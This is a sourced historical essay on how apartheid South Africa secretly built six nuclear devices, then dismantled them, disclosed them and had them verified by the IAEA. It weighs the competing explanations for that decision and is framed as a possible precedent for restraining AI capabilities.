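# South Africa's voluntary nuclear disarmament as a precedent for AI capability restraint

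## How South Africa built six nuclear devices, 1970 to 1989

South Africa is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its apartheid government completed six devices in secret by 1989, dismantled them in 1990 and 1991, and told the world in March 1993. The case interests people who ask whether AI companies or governments could hold back a powerful capability, because South Africa already had the weapons and no outside power took them away.

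The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 keep their weapons, provided they promise to negotiate disarmament. All other members agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the accounting, surveillance and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. South Africa did not join the treaty until 1991. Before then, safeguards covered its research reactor, SAFARI-1, and its power station at Koeberg, but not its uranium enrichment plant, the facility most important for making a bomb.

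That plant enriched uranium, raising its share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Mined uranium contains less than 1% uranium-235, and power stations like Koeberg need a few percent. Uranium with 20% or more is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), which South Africa's devices used.

### Uranium and a "peaceful" explosive

South Africa's nuclear program began with its own uranium ore and American help. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *South African Nuclear Program* (2018), the country sold the United States and Britain more than 40,000 tons of uranium concentrate in the decades after 1945, and in 1957 the United States agreed to share a research reactor and its fuel. On 20 July 1970, Prime Minister John Vorster told parliament that South African scientists had developed their own uranium enrichment process. He stressed its peaceful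 purpose and offered to accept safeguards, subject to conditions.

Waldo Stumpf (1995), who headed the state's Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) when the programme ended, gives the fullest insider account of what followed. Construction of the pilot enrichment plant, the Y Plant, began in 1971 next to the Pelindaba research centre near Pretoria. Its first stages started up in late 1974 and the whole plant in March 1977. It produced its first small quantity of HEU in January 1978. In August 1979 a runaway chemical reaction in the process gas shut the plant down. It restarted in April 1980 but produced no more HEU until July 1981, and then ran until February 1990.

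The Y Plant also supplied civilian reactors. After the United States stopped supplying SAFARI-1 in 1976, the plant made fuel for that reactor, and for part of 1986 it switched to producing low-enriched uranium for test fuel at Koeberg. An outsider could not have determined the plant's purpose from its existence alone.

The explosives work was also presented as civilian. In the 1960s the United States was studying nuclear blasts for civil engineering under its Plowshare programme, and in 1969 South Africa's Atomic Energy Board, the AEC's predecessor, set up a committee to study whether the mining industry could use them. The mining minister authorised secret research in 1971. In 1974 the Board reported that it could build such an explosive, and Vorster approved its development and an underground test site. *The ANC and Apartheid South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* describes that approval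 as covering a single device. Stumpf attributes the secrecy to the sensitivity of the enrichment project and the hostile reaction to India's nuclear explosion the same year.

The people who ran the programme disagree about when its purpose changed from mining to deterrence. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), President F. W. de Klerk dated the decision to build a limited deterrent to "as early as 1974". The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), which inspectors compiled from official documents, programme records and interviews, also reports that Vorster redefined the work in 1974. Stumpf writes that the official aim remained peaceful until about 1977 and that a deterrent strategy was approved in April 1978. The chronology in Barletta and Ellington's *South Africa’s Nuclear Weapons Program* (1999) gives two further dates. A US intelligence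 report of 1983 put the formal start of a weapons programme in 1973, while officials of Armscor, the state arms company, put the shift in October 1978, a month after P. W. Botha became prime minister.

The date of the decision to build a deterrent limits which events could have caused it. Cuban troops began to build up in Angola in 1975, Washington cut off the SAFARI fuel in 1976, and the United Nations imposed an arms embargo in November 1977. If Vorster made the decision in 1974, these events cannot have prompted it, though they may well have hardened it, which is roughly how de Klerk told it. Stumpf argues that the American fuel cut-offs were probably the point at which isolation backfired and pushed South Africa towards a full weapons capability. His argument is much stronger if the decision came later, as he claims. He also ran the successor to the body that did the early work, so he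 had some interest in saying that the work began peacefully. The 1974 date looks better supported, but the documentary evidence is thin. Barletta and Ellington record that officials destroyed the last policy documents on the day of de Klerk's speech.

### The Kalahari site and the six devices

By mid-1977 the Board had built a full-scale device without HEU, and workers had sunk two test shafts at Vastrap in the Kalahari Desert. The plan was to rehearse with depleted uranium in August 1977, which would test the mechanism without a nuclear explosion, and to hold a real test in 1978. On 30 July a Soviet satellite detected the site. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, and under diplomatic pressure South Africa covered the shafts with concrete slabs and left. The programme lost its test site but little time, because the Y Plant had yet to produce any HEU. André Buys, who later chaired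 Armscor's working group on nuclear strategy, says in the book chapter *Apartheid and Aggression* that "we were just waiting for a sufficient quantity of enriched uranium".

All the devices were of the gun type, the simplest kind of nuclear weapon, which drives together pieces of highly enriched uranium that are each too small to sustain an explosive chain reaction alone. The United States dropped a bomb of this type on Hiroshima without first testing one, and Buys gives that precedent as his reason for thinking a test unnecessary. Stumpf recalls that the cancelled rehearsal did "not really" reduce confidence, because scientists had already tried the main steps separately. South Africa could therefore believe that it had a working weapon without setting off an explosion that others could detect.

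The Board built a second, smaller device in 1978, which received its HEU in November 1979. It was for a demonstration: crews could move it quickly to the Kalahari and set it off underground to prove that South Africa had the bomb. Armscor later declined to count it as a "qualified" design, meaning that nobody could give adequate assurance that it would explode when intended, or that it would not explode by accident.

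On 22 September 1979, two months before that device had its uranium, an American satellite recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic. A panel of scientists convened by President Carter judged that the flash was probably not nuclear, but the CIA and several other US agencies and laboratories disagreed. Stumpf denies that South Africa was involved, while the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History considers a joint South African-Israeli test the most likely explanation.

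In 1979 the government made Armscor responsible for building the weapons, with the AEC supplying HEU and theoretical work. Armscor's new factory, the Circle, opened in May 1981, about 15 kilometres from Pelindaba. Stumpf and the IAEA date its first device to December 1982, while other sources in Barletta and Ellington's chronology give April. Armscor then built less than one device a year, which matched the Y Plant's output of HEU.

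These early Armscor bombs were still prototypes. Engineers then spent years checking that a bomb would stay safe and secure in storage, in delivery and in a range of accidents, and the first production model qualified only in August 1987. By November 1989 Armscor had finished four more, along with the HEU core and some other parts of a seventh device. On the IAEA's account, the familiar total of six therefore consists of five bombs that an aircraft could deliver and the old demonstration device, which Armscor never converted. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, instead lists six air-deliverable weapons, and the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History counts eight by including the unfinished bomb and one for training.

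NTI estimates that each device held 50 to 60 kilograms of HEU and would have yielded 10 to 18 kilotons, a range that includes the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Armscor officials gave the same yield range. The yield remains an estimate because no device was ever fired.

The programme was cheap for what it produced. Stumpf puts the total at under R680 million over ten years, or about US$200 million at the 1995 exchange rate. Roughly 1,000 people worked on it over its lifetime, and about 400 at its height. Stumpf contrasts its cost with the far larger reported cost of Iraq's programme and concludes that expense need not hold a country back. He also thinks a reasonably advanced industrial country can overcome the technological barriers, particularly if its technical goals are as modest as South Africa's were.

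South Africa may have had outside help with the program, although de Klerk told parliament that the country had acquired no weapons technology or materials from anyone. According to the museum's history, South Africa traded 50 tons of uranium concentrate to Israel for 30 grams of tritium, a form of hydrogen that can boost a bomb's yield. The IAEA confirms that the AEC received some tritium in 1977, but found that it sat in storage for a decade and then went into commercial light sources. If the museum's account is right, the trade contradicts de Klerk's statement but doesn't change who made the six devices.

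In September 1985 Botha, by then state president, reviewed the programme and confirmed a limit of seven devices. He stopped work towards plutonium weapons but let limited research on more advanced designs continue. Looking back, Stumpf sees this as possibly the first sign of the later turnaround. That may be generous. The halt to plutonium work was a real restriction, but the limit of seven was not, since a government committee had already recommended that number in July 1979 and Armscor was preparing in the late 1980s to replace all seven devices with upgraded versions by 2000.

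### What the devices were for

Until 1974, white-ruled South Africa had friendly territory to its north in the Portuguese colonies of Angola and Mozambique, and in Rhodesia, which had its own white-minority government. A military coup in Lisbon that April led to independence for Angola and Mozambique in 1975, under governments hostile to apartheid. Cuban troops with Soviet equipment arrived in Angola, eventually reaching a peak of 50,000. South Africa invaded Angola in 1975 and fought there, on and off, until 1988. It also controlled Namibia, then called South West Africa, whose independence movement now had safe havens across the border.

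South Africa's army was stronger than any of its neighbours' and, for most of the war, than the Cubans it faced. Officials feared a larger Soviet intervention that would overturn this advantage. Some also worried about Soviet nuclear weapons. Magnus Malan, a former defence minister, said that "the Russians had one and we had the Russians in Angola" (quoted in van Wyk and Möser, *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, 2019).

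Help from the West looked less likely each year. The US Congress ended covert American involvement in Angola in 1976. After the Soweto uprising that June, many young black South Africans went abroad and received military training. The arms embargo followed in 1977, when South Africa also lost its seat on the IAEA's board to Egypt. A 1978 US law barred nuclear exports to countries outside the NPT, and Washington applied it to contracts already signed. South Africa could not collect the uranium the Americans had enriched for Koeberg, but still had to pay for the work. Apartheid was the main reason for this isolation, and the government would not give it up. Stumpf reports that ministers therefore saw no value in joining the NPT without domestic reform.

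The strategy of April 1978 tried to turn the bomb into a way of getting help. It had three phases:

1. South Africa would neither confirm nor deny that it had nuclear weapons.
2. If an enemy threatened its territory, it would consider telling one or more major powers in private, the United States above all.
3. If that brought no intervention, it would consider announcing the weapons publicly or exploding one underground.

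The plan was aimed at Washington at least as much as at Moscow or Havana. Jeremy Shearar, a former South African ambassador to the United Nations, recalled for *Apartheid and Aggression* that the reasoning was that Western governments would pledge support to prevent a test. Several officials suggested that Cuban or Angolan forces crossing into Namibia would have been enough to set the plan in motion, though the exact threshold remains unclear. It required only one crude device and a test shaft in the desert, and South Africa had both from late 1979. The plan never went beyond its first phase.

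Some insiders now dismiss the idea of gaining leverage this way. David Steward, de Klerk's former chief of staff, calls it "completely cock-eyed", and Deon Fourie, who taught nuclear strategy to South African officers, blames "haywire thinking" at the top. *Apartheid and Aggression* rejects this view and finds a deliberate logic, drawing on interviews and declassified documents. The chapter tests a theory that nuclear weapons embolden the states that acquire them, so finding a deliberate logic would support its argument. Still, it is hard to explain the written strategy, and a demonstration device that matched it so closely, as the result of confusion. Nobody ever found out whether Washington would have responded as planned.

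Sources disagree more sharply about whether South Africa planned to use the devices in war. Stumpf says the government never foresaw a battlefield role because it knew that using the devices would bring massive retaliation, and de Klerk also said that South Africa never intended to use them. Pretorius, drawing on von Wielligh and on Albright and Stricker, reports instead that officials recommended a fourth phase and planned seven warheads for missiles. *Apartheid and Aggression* also describes glide bombs from 1983 and plans for delivery by ballistic missile and artillery gun, and NTI notes that a missile was under development with Israel. This does not prove that the government had decided to fight with the weapons, since a deterrent is more credible if it can reach a target. But a strategy that ended with an underground test did not need bombers or missiles. Stumpf's denial may accurately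 describe approved policy but leave out what the engineers were preparing for.

South Africa kept the option of a nuclear test almost until the program ended. As fighting in Angola escalated in 1987 and 1988, Armscor returned to the Kalahari, built a shed over one of the abandoned test shafts and checked whether the shaft could still hold a device.

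## Dismantling, disclosure and inspection, 1989 to the present

De Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon asked officials how South Africa could dismantle its devices and join the NPT as a state without nuclear weapons. He approved their plan in principle that November. Most of the dates below are from Stumpf, because he ran the operation. PPNN (1993), a summary of South African policy for a workshop in Zimbabwe nine days after de Klerk's speech, gives a different date from Stumpf's for the Y Plant's closure, 18 February 1990.

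| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| November 1989 | De Klerk approves dismantling in principle |
| 1 February 1990 | The Y Plant closes |
| 26 February 1990 | De Klerk confirms the order in writing |
| July 1990 | Work starts on taking apart the first device |
| End of June 1991 | Dismantling is essentially complete |
| 10 July 1991 | South Africa joins the NPT |
| 5–6 September 1991 | The last HEU returns to the AEC |
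| 16 September 1991 | South Africa and the IAEA sign a safeguards agreement |
| 30 October 1991 | South Africa submits its inventory of nuclear material |
| 24 March 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament about the devices |

### Taking the devices apart

Stumpf chaired a steering committee of senior officials from the AEC, Armscor and the defence force, so the organisations that had made the weapons also got rid of them. The website Nuclear Weapon Archive reproduces the committee's brief, which was to take the six devices apart, melt down their HEU and that of the unfinished seventh, clean and convert Armscor's factory, destroy the hardware and design information, close the Y Plant, and advise the government on when to join the NPT.

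Armscor recast the highly enriched uranium into ingots and shipped it to Pelindaba at night. According to David Albright, an American researcher whose account Nuclear Weapon Archive reprints, military guards patrolled the road at first, but Armscor stopped using them after local people noticed them and one demanded to know what was happening. At the factory, workers took down walls and dug out the concrete floor of the uranium workshop until radiation fell to background levels. An Armscor official said they wanted the factory clean enough that they could plausibly deny the programme had ever existed.

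The last HEU left Armscor eight weeks after South Africa joined the NPT, according to the dates in Stumpf's paper, although the paper opens by claiming that the deterrent was fully dismantled before accession. The IAEA confirms that the transfers ran from 14 March to 6 September 1991. Keeping HEU at Armscor after accession probably did not breach the treaty, because an ingot of HEU is not a weapon. South Africa's duty to declare the material began with its safeguards agreement, ten days after the last shipment.

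Accounts of the hardware conflict more seriously with the official sequence. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, was the only IAEA employee on the 1993 inspection team with clearance to examine the designs. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020) reports that the devices stayed intact in storage, without their HEU, until 1993 in case the government wanted to restart the programme. PPNN and Stumpf report that the dismantling was finished by mid-1991. Albright's account falls between the two. He reports that the main non-nuclear parts survived and that much of the destruction started in 1992.

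Some of this disagreement may be over the meaning of "dismantled", since Stumpf could have counted a device as dismantled once its HEU was removed. But the IAEA's chronology also shows that de Klerk ordered the destruction of the programme's documents only on 17 March 1993, a week before his speech, and that staff finished on 23 March. So for about 20 months South Africa was an NPT member with weapon-grade uranium at one site and many of the parts and drawings for a bomb at another. The claim that this was a deliberate hedge depends on Kelley's account, and he cites no document for it.

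De Klerk also appointed an independent auditor, Wynand Mouton, a retired physics professor who answered directly to him. De Klerk told parliament that Mouton had to satisfy himself that "every gram of nuclear material" was accounted for and that all the hardware and design information was gone. De Klerk said this had been done. According to Kelley, however, Mouton largely confined himself to the removal of the highly enriched uranium and its return to the Atomic Energy Corporation, which seems to have gone well, and did not oversee the destruction of the other components or the technical papers. Kelley calls the destruction of the components haphazard.

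Staff destroyed the most sensitive parts by cutting them up, melting them or, for explosive components, detonating them. They also destroyed most of the classified documents. They cut the gun barrels so that nobody could use them again but kept the pieces, and they stored the tungsten-copper blocks that had surrounded the uranium. Machine tools became available for commercial work. By Kelley's account, the engineers paid little attention to computer codes, and they judged papers on more advanced bombs not to be sensitive because that research had never produced a weapon.

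South Africa also kept all the HEU, which is the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. A country with that much HEU and experienced engineers could make new gun barrels fairly easily. After September 1991, the inspectors' seals on the uranium were a greater obstacle to rebuilding the weapons than the loss of the scrapped hardware.

When the IAEA team arrived in April 1993, it asked South Africa to finish the dismantling and set a standard for it. A component counted as destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if nobody could recognise its function, or if rebuilding it would be no faster or cheaper than starting again. The team applied much the same standard to the Kalahari test shafts, which workers filled in July 1993 with sand and plugs of reinforced concrete so that reopening them would be harder or more expensive than digging new ones. The standard was demanding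 for hardware but did not address people's knowledge.

### Why the government kept quiet, and why it stopped

The NPT's obligations apply only from the day a state joins, so South Africa had no duty to disclose weapons it no longer had. Officials still considered an announcement in 1991 but decided against it. *South Africa's Secret Nuclear Weapons* (1994), a report by the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) in Washington, cites two reasons given by Stumpf. The government feared confrontational inspections like those then under way in Iraq, and the country's political strife made the programme hard to acknowledge. PPNN also gives both reasons and makes the same point about the NPT.

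The fear of being treated like Iraq had some basis. Inspectors there had destroyed many buildings and supervised the destruction of equipment worth millions of dollars. Most of the team that came to South Africa had worked in Iraq, and Kelley recalls that they arrived expecting lies and obstruction, although relations improved within a day or two. The legal argument correctly shows that South Africa was allowed to stay silent, but not why it chose to. According to Albright, some of those involved did not believe the programme would ever become public.

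Evidence of the weapons programme was emerging before South Africa disclosed it. The country's inventory of October 1991 included a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal, about 400 kilograms by Nuclear Weapon Archive's figures, and inspectors could guess what it had been for. They had no right to an explanation, because the safeguards agreement covered only the material and not its history. But other governments were passing information to the IAEA. *Verificación nuclear en Sudafrica*, a 1995 article by Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three of the agency's senior safeguards officials, reports that inspectors then took environmental samples at the Kalahari site and at abandoned buildings near Pelindaba, including the one where scientists had tested the HEU for the first device. South African officials let the inspectors in but said they did not know in detail what the sites had been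 used for.

By then, South Africa was offering inspectors access "anywhere, any time", and the IAEA made good use of the offer. But South Africa was not yet explaining to inspectors what they were seeing.

News of the uranium then leaked to the press. In late 1992 the African National Congress (ANC), which expected to win the country's first democratic election, alleged that the government might have hidden some of the uranium from the IAEA. De Klerk admitted in his speech that such allegations were taking on "the dimensions of a campaign" and harming the nuclear industry, which wanted to export. He disclosed the devices, denied that South Africa had ever carried out a secret nuclear test, and opened the sites and records to the IAEA. No treaty forced him to do this, but the disclosure was less spontaneous than the dismantling because he spoke after 16 months of inspections, when the ANC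 and reporters were already close to the truth.

### The claim that nobody helped

Later evidence has undermined de Klerk's denial of foreign help more than any other part of his speech. A timeline by Kelley, a member of the inspection team, now supports the reported trade of uranium for tritium. It records four containers of tritium arriving from Israel in 1977. The AEC also studied how to use tritium in boosted bombs.

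ISIS describes a long, secret collaboration with Israel on armaments, and secret purchasing networks in Europe and the United States that brought in machine tools, furnaces and other equipment for the weapons programme. France supplied small amounts of uranium gas outside safeguards. But ISIS concludes from the available evidence that Israel probably did not give significant help with the design of the devices, and that Armscor is unlikely to have used any such help. De Klerk's denial was therefore false as he worded it, though a denial limited to the design of the devices might have been true.

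The IAEA could not verify de Klerk's denial of foreign help, because South Africa refused to discuss its foreign suppliers. The purchases had broken international sanctions, and naming those involved could have led to prosecutions. South Africa also refused to discuss military delivery systems. Kelley says that officials occasionally broke both rules in private conversation and that neither rule hindered the work much. That may be true of the inspectors' main task, which was to establish whether the weapons were gone.

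### Checking that nothing was missing

Inspectors can confirm that a declaration is correct by visiting each store, counting the containers and measuring their contents. Confirming that it is complete is harder because they must also determine whether the state has material it did not declare, which they cannot simply count. In South Africa, the worry was that the Y Plant, which had run for years without safeguards, might have made more HEU than the government declared.

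The IAEA approached this by treating the plant as a set of accounts. Enrichment moves uranium-235 around but neither creates nor destroys it, so over the plant's lifetime:

uranium-235 in the natural uranium fed in = uranium-235 in the enriched products + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + uranium-235 in losses

Von Baeckmann and colleagues set out how the team used this:

1. It compared the declared stock with South Africa's records of production, imports and use. These agreed.
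2. It calculated the uranium-235 balance and compared it with the natural uranium that had gone in. This produced "apparent discrepancies", which could mean that some uranium-235 was missing.
3. It went back through the records to explain the gap, especially those on HEU recovered from the plant after it closed. The gap shrank a good deal.
4. It checked the answer by another route. Several thousand operating records showed, day by day, how many separation units were working, how much gas went in, and how enriched the gas was at each end. From these the team worked out how much HEU the plant could have made, and compared that with the declaration.

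The plant's depleted uranium waste caused the trouble with the material balance. Stumpf explains that it filled more than 270 cylinders and contained far more uranium-235 than the HEU did. Because depleted uranium was worth so little, nobody had mixed the contents evenly or analysed them as accurately as safeguards require.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose a plant takes in 272 tonnes of natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235 and so contains about 1,934 kilograms of it. Suppose 270 tonnes come out as depleted uranium, one tonne to a cylinder, and their average uranium-235 content is recorded as 0.50%. The cylinders would then hold 1,350 kilograms of uranium-235, and the other 584 kilograms must be in the enriched products or the losses. If the true average is 0.48%, the cylinders hold only 1,296 kilograms, and 54 kilograms recorded as waste are somewhere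 else. A 4% error in measuring the waste could therefore hide more uranium-235 than a South African device with 55 kilograms of HEU at 90% enrichment contained, which was just under 50 kilograms.

Measuring the waste properly was hardly practical. According to PPNN, there were more than 600 cylinders from South Africa's two enrichment plants combined, and each would need two weeks of mixing before it could be sampled. Mixing them one at a time would take about 23 years. The operating records were therefore essential, because they gave an estimate of HEU production that did not depend on the cylinders.

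The other plant, the Z Plant, had made low-enriched fuel for Koeberg, and its accounts contained this kind of error. Von Baeckmann and colleagues report that its bookkeepers had entered inaccurate nominal values for the depleted uranium. The operating records showed that in one period much more uranium-235 had gone into the waste store than the accounts listed, and samples from the cylinders confirmed it. Correcting the accounts to include this uranium-235 essentially closed the gap.

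### What the IAEA concluded

The IAEA first reported in September 1992, six months before the speech. Its team had found "no evidence" that South Africa's list of facilities or its inventory was incomplete, but noted the apparent discrepancies. Later evidence indicates that this finding was right about the uranium. The inspectors reached it without any official account of the bomb programme and while parts of the bombs were still in storage.

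After the speech, the team gained nuclear weapons experts and a wider brief, and it made three longer visits between April and August 1993. In its report that September, the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the Y Plant's uranium-235 balance was consistent with the uranium fed into it, and that the HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. All the HEU supplied to the weapons programme had been returned to the AEC by the time the safeguards agreement took effect. The team found "no indication" of any remaining sensitive components that South Africa had not made useless or converted to other purposes.

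The IAEA chose its cautious wording deliberately. When South Africa later gave the agency a ploughshare made from the metal of one of its devices, the agency's head explained that the wording reflected generally satisfactory findings but also the "impossibility" of categorical statements in this kind of work (*Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation by the Minister*). Stumpf writes of a "positive verdict" by the agency's General Conference, but the conference's resolution only "takes note" of the report.

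The evidence had gaps. South Africa had no records of the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental devices, because staff had treated it as ordinary metal. Nobody had documented the dismantling of the demonstration device. For the weapon designs, the agency relied largely on Kelley, who was joined in June by a Russian contractor. US secrecy rules allowed Kelley to give the Director General only a summary. These gaps barely affect the central finding about HEU, which rests on the accounts and the operating logs. Kelley (2023) judges that the HEU accounting was complicated but well within the ability of the IAEA's accountants. They could do it because South Africa had kept the logs and handed over copies of several thousand of them.

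The check on the weapons themselves would now be difficult to repeat. The IAEA team advised South Africa to destroy its remaining archive records after three months, a sensible way to keep bomb designs from spreading. The agency then mislaid its own files. Kelley reports that some turned up in 2008, but that a clerk destroyed them the next year. Harris writes in *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy* that neither the apartheid government nor its successors systematically released information on the programme. Much of the detailed history therefore depends on participants' memories.

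### What South Africa still has

Special monitoring lasted until 2004, when IAEA inspectors returned to the main sites, interviewed staff, and found that other industries had taken over what was left of the programme. The agency's statement for 2010, 19 years after South Africa joined the NPT, was the first to include the country among the states where it judged all nuclear material to be in peaceful use.

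South Africa kept its HEU. De Klerk said in 1993 that it would be used to make medical isotopes in the SAFARI-1 reactor, and officials at the time had no plans to send any of it abroad. How much remains is uncertain because the inventory is confidential. NTI gives about 185 pounds (84 kilograms) as of 2015. BusinessTech's *South Africa refuses to let go of its nuclear explosives* (2015) relayed an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity, an American news organisation, which estimated that the stock, held in a former silver vault at Pelindaba, was enough for half a dozen bombs. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. Six devices of the old design would need 300 kilograms or more, and 84 kilograms would make only one. Even by the IAEA's planning figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per weapon, 84 kilograms of HEU would be enough for three. On either estimate, South Africa still has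 enough material for at least one bomb.

South Africa has also claimed the right to enrich uranium, which the NPT does not forbid if the purpose is peaceful and the plant is under safeguards. Enrichment work continued after disarmament. The Z Plant ran until March 1995, and by then the AEC was building a laser enrichment module, under safeguards, inside the old Y Plant. Skills also survived, and Kelley considers that Somchem, the explosives factory near Cape Town where the bomb work began, kept a larger reserve of relevant technology than the better-known sites around Pretoria.

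Pretorius argues from this kind of evidence that staying disarmed is a choice South Africa has to keep making, which seems right. Scrapping the devices made a return to nuclear weapons slower and easier to detect, but not impossible. Successive governments have added legal barriers to a return and made it more damaging to the country's reputation. A 1993 act made it a crime for any South African to help develop nuclear weapons. In 1998 South Africa ratified the treaty that makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and in 1999 it ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests. It ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether in February 2019, according to South African History Online's *The Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons*. A later parliament could repeal the act, and the NPT allows a member to withdraw at three months' notice.

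## Why South Africa gave the devices up

De Klerk told parliament in 1993 that the devices had become "superfluous" once the military threat faded, and that they hindered better foreign relations. Others soon suspected that his white government, which was about to lose power, also wanted to keep the ANC from inheriting nuclear weapons. Interviews and archives have since revealed much about the decision, but how much each motive mattered to De Klerk is still uncertain.

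### The fading threat

In December 1988 South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed accords in New York that sent the Cuban troops home and led to Namibia's independence. In Gulf News' *South Africa*, a reprint of a 2013 essay, de Klerk makes these accords central to his explanation. He also says that the fall of the Berlin Wall and the collapse of Soviet communism removed another of the country's main concerns. Foreign Affairs' *Why South Africa Gave Up the Bomb* (1993) gives similar reasons.

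Some of these events came too late to have prompted the decision to disarm. By Stumpf's account, de Klerk announced his plan to ministers and officials in September 1989. The Berlin Wall fell that November, and the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, three months after the last HEU had left Armscor. The fall of the Wall may have reinforced the decision, since de Klerk approved the plan the same month, but it cannot have prompted it. The New York accords and the Soviet Union's retreat from African wars under Mikhail Gorbachev could have prompted it.

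The fading threat explains why South Africa could do without the devices, but not why it destroyed them. Liberman (2001) drew on dozens of interviews with the country's nuclear policymakers for *The Rise and Fall of the South African Bomb*. He points out that "a residual nuclear capability would not have endangered South African security" (quoted in Babbage 2004, *White Elephants*). Scrapping the capability also saved little money, because the programme was so cheap.

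*ANC welcomes 'confession'* (Carlin, 1993) reports that the ANC called the talk of Soviet expansion "disingenuous" and said the weapons were meant only to deter democracy. The written strategy of 1978 does not support that account of their purpose, since it dealt with attacks from outside. But Liberman judges that the outside threat was remote and that nuclear weapons were of limited use against it. If so, the end of that threat cannot have changed very much.

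### The cost of isolation

By the late 1980s sanctions were hurting South Africa. Its economy grew by about 1.6% a year between 1975 and 1991 while its population grew by 3%, and one report put the cost of financial sanctions alone at $15 billion to $27 billion. Foreign Minister Pik Botha, who was not related to P. W. Botha, told de Klerk that better relations with the world required releasing Nelson Mandela, the imprisoned ANC leader, and giving up the bomb. De Klerk says he had already decided to do both.

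The political scientist Reid Pauly argues in *The Art of Coercion* (2025) that a threat works only if the target believes that giving in will end the punishment. In his account, pressure had failed until then because South African leaders did not believe this. Foreign governments wanted them to join the NPT and to end apartheid, and often punished them for both at once. The US Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act of 1986, for example, banned nuclear cooperation until South Africa signed the NPT, but listed that ban among its measures against apartheid. Buys, the Armscor strategist, said of the 1977 crisis over the Kalahari test site, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty," and Pauly's chapter on South Africa takes its title from this remark.

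De Klerk escaped this problem by conceding on both issues at once. Babbage, then a master's student in international affairs, objects that ending apartheid would have been enough. The terms of the American sanctions support her. President George H. W. Bush told de Klerk that South Africa had to meet five conditions, on political prisoners, the state of emergency, banned parties, two apartheid laws and talks on democracy, and none of them concerned nuclear weapons. Bush lifted the sanctions on 10 July 1991, the day South Africa joined the NPT, but de Klerk had met the last of the conditions by June.

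The nuclear rewards were also modest. According to van Wyk and Möser, the enrichment services that the AEC hoped to sell after joining were too expensive for the world market. When South African officials met the American, British and Soviet governments in December 1989, those governments could offer little while apartheid lasted, but South Africa went ahead with the dismantling.

De Klerk wanted South Africa to join the NPT, which would bar it from keeping the bombs and bring inspectors to the Y Plant. In November 1989 AEC officials warned that even three years of cleaning would probably leave traces of 95% enriched uranium there, and inspectors who found them would want to account for the material. Liberman may be right that a small secret arsenal was safe enough while South Africa stayed outside the treaty, but once it joined, inspectors could have uncovered the breach. This seems the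 best explanation for why de Klerk destroyed the devices instead of just locking them away.

Some writers credit foreign governments more directly. Purkitt and Burgess (2002), in *South Africa's Nuclear Decisions*, claim that the United States increased its pressure from late 1986 and threatened to treat South Africa as a "hostile nation" if it kept the weapons. Babbage, who reports the claim, notes that much of it comes from one South African academic, Renfrew Christie.

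In *The Twilight of the Bombs* (2010), Richard Rhodes, a historian of the atomic bomb, credits American and Soviet intelligence cooperation and diplomatic pressure with delaying the programme and eventually leading the government to destroy its arsenal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Book review*. The two powers stopped the Kalahari test in 1977, but Pauly finds that the crisis pushed South Africa towards building weapons. In January 1989 the CIA still didn't foresee a change of policy, although it might have if American pressure was about to succeed.

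Rhodes also dates the arsenal rather late, saying in Patel's 2023 interview *Richard Rhodes — The making of the atomic bomb* that South Africa built "a few bombs in the late 1980s". That fits Armscor's production models, but Stumpf dates the first devices to 1979 and 1982.

### The prospect of an ANC government

The suspicion that white leaders wanted to keep the bomb from the ANC goes back at least to 1995, when the American scholar Mitchell Reiss called it the "more cynical" explanation. Libya and the Palestine Liberation Organization had supported the ANC, and in late 1992 foreign newspapers suggested that an ANC government might sell nuclear material to Cuba or the PLO in return for past support. The ANC blamed South African intelligence for these stories.

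Babbage makes the fullest case for this motive. She draws on the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, who argued that governments join binding international agreements partly to limit what their successors can do. Joining means giving up some sovereignty, but this mattered little to de Klerk's government because it expected to leave office. As evidence she cites the speed of his decision, his choice of a committee chairman who already opposed the programme, and his assurance in 1993 that the country "will never be able to get the nuclear device again".

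Most of this evidence is circumstantial, and a president who only wanted to end South Africa's isolation might have done the same things. Moravcsik was also writing mainly about new democracies protecting themselves against a return to dictatorship, whereas in Babbage's account an undemocratic government constrains a democratic one.

Van Wyk and Möser found more direct evidence. A Foreign Affairs memo of 17 November 1989 records that the AEC wanted to join the NPT as soon as possible because the ANC might take over. Niel Barnard, who headed the National Intelligence Service, later called the danger of the weapons passing to the ANC "an important reason for dismantling the nuclear arsenal". He worried especially about Mandela's closeness to the Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi. Pauly also accepts this motive and describes it as racist fear of a Black-majority government.

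De Klerk never gave fear of the ANC as a reason, according to van Wyk and the historian Robin Möser. Stumpf said he never got the impression that de Klerk feared the ANC would act irresponsibly. He thought the problem was that handing power to the majority was complicated enough without handing over bombs too. Möser later interviewed de Klerk and other officials for *Disarming Apartheid* (2024). According to MacKinnon's (2025) review, *Robin E. Möser. Disarming Apartheid*, Möser allowed that some security officials may have had such fears, but found no evidence in the archives or interviews that they led to disarmament.

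That is hard to reconcile with Barnard's statement, or with the 1989 memo that Möser himself co-published, unless Möser meant only de Klerk's motives. The memo dates from two months after de Klerk announced his intentions, so it explains the AEC's hurry better than it explains his decision. De Klerk's silence proves little either way, because a president negotiating with the ANC had good reason not to say that he didn't trust it with nuclear weapons. MacKinnon also criticises Möser for neglecting ANC sources, although those would be better evidence of what the ANC wanted than of what de Klerk feared.

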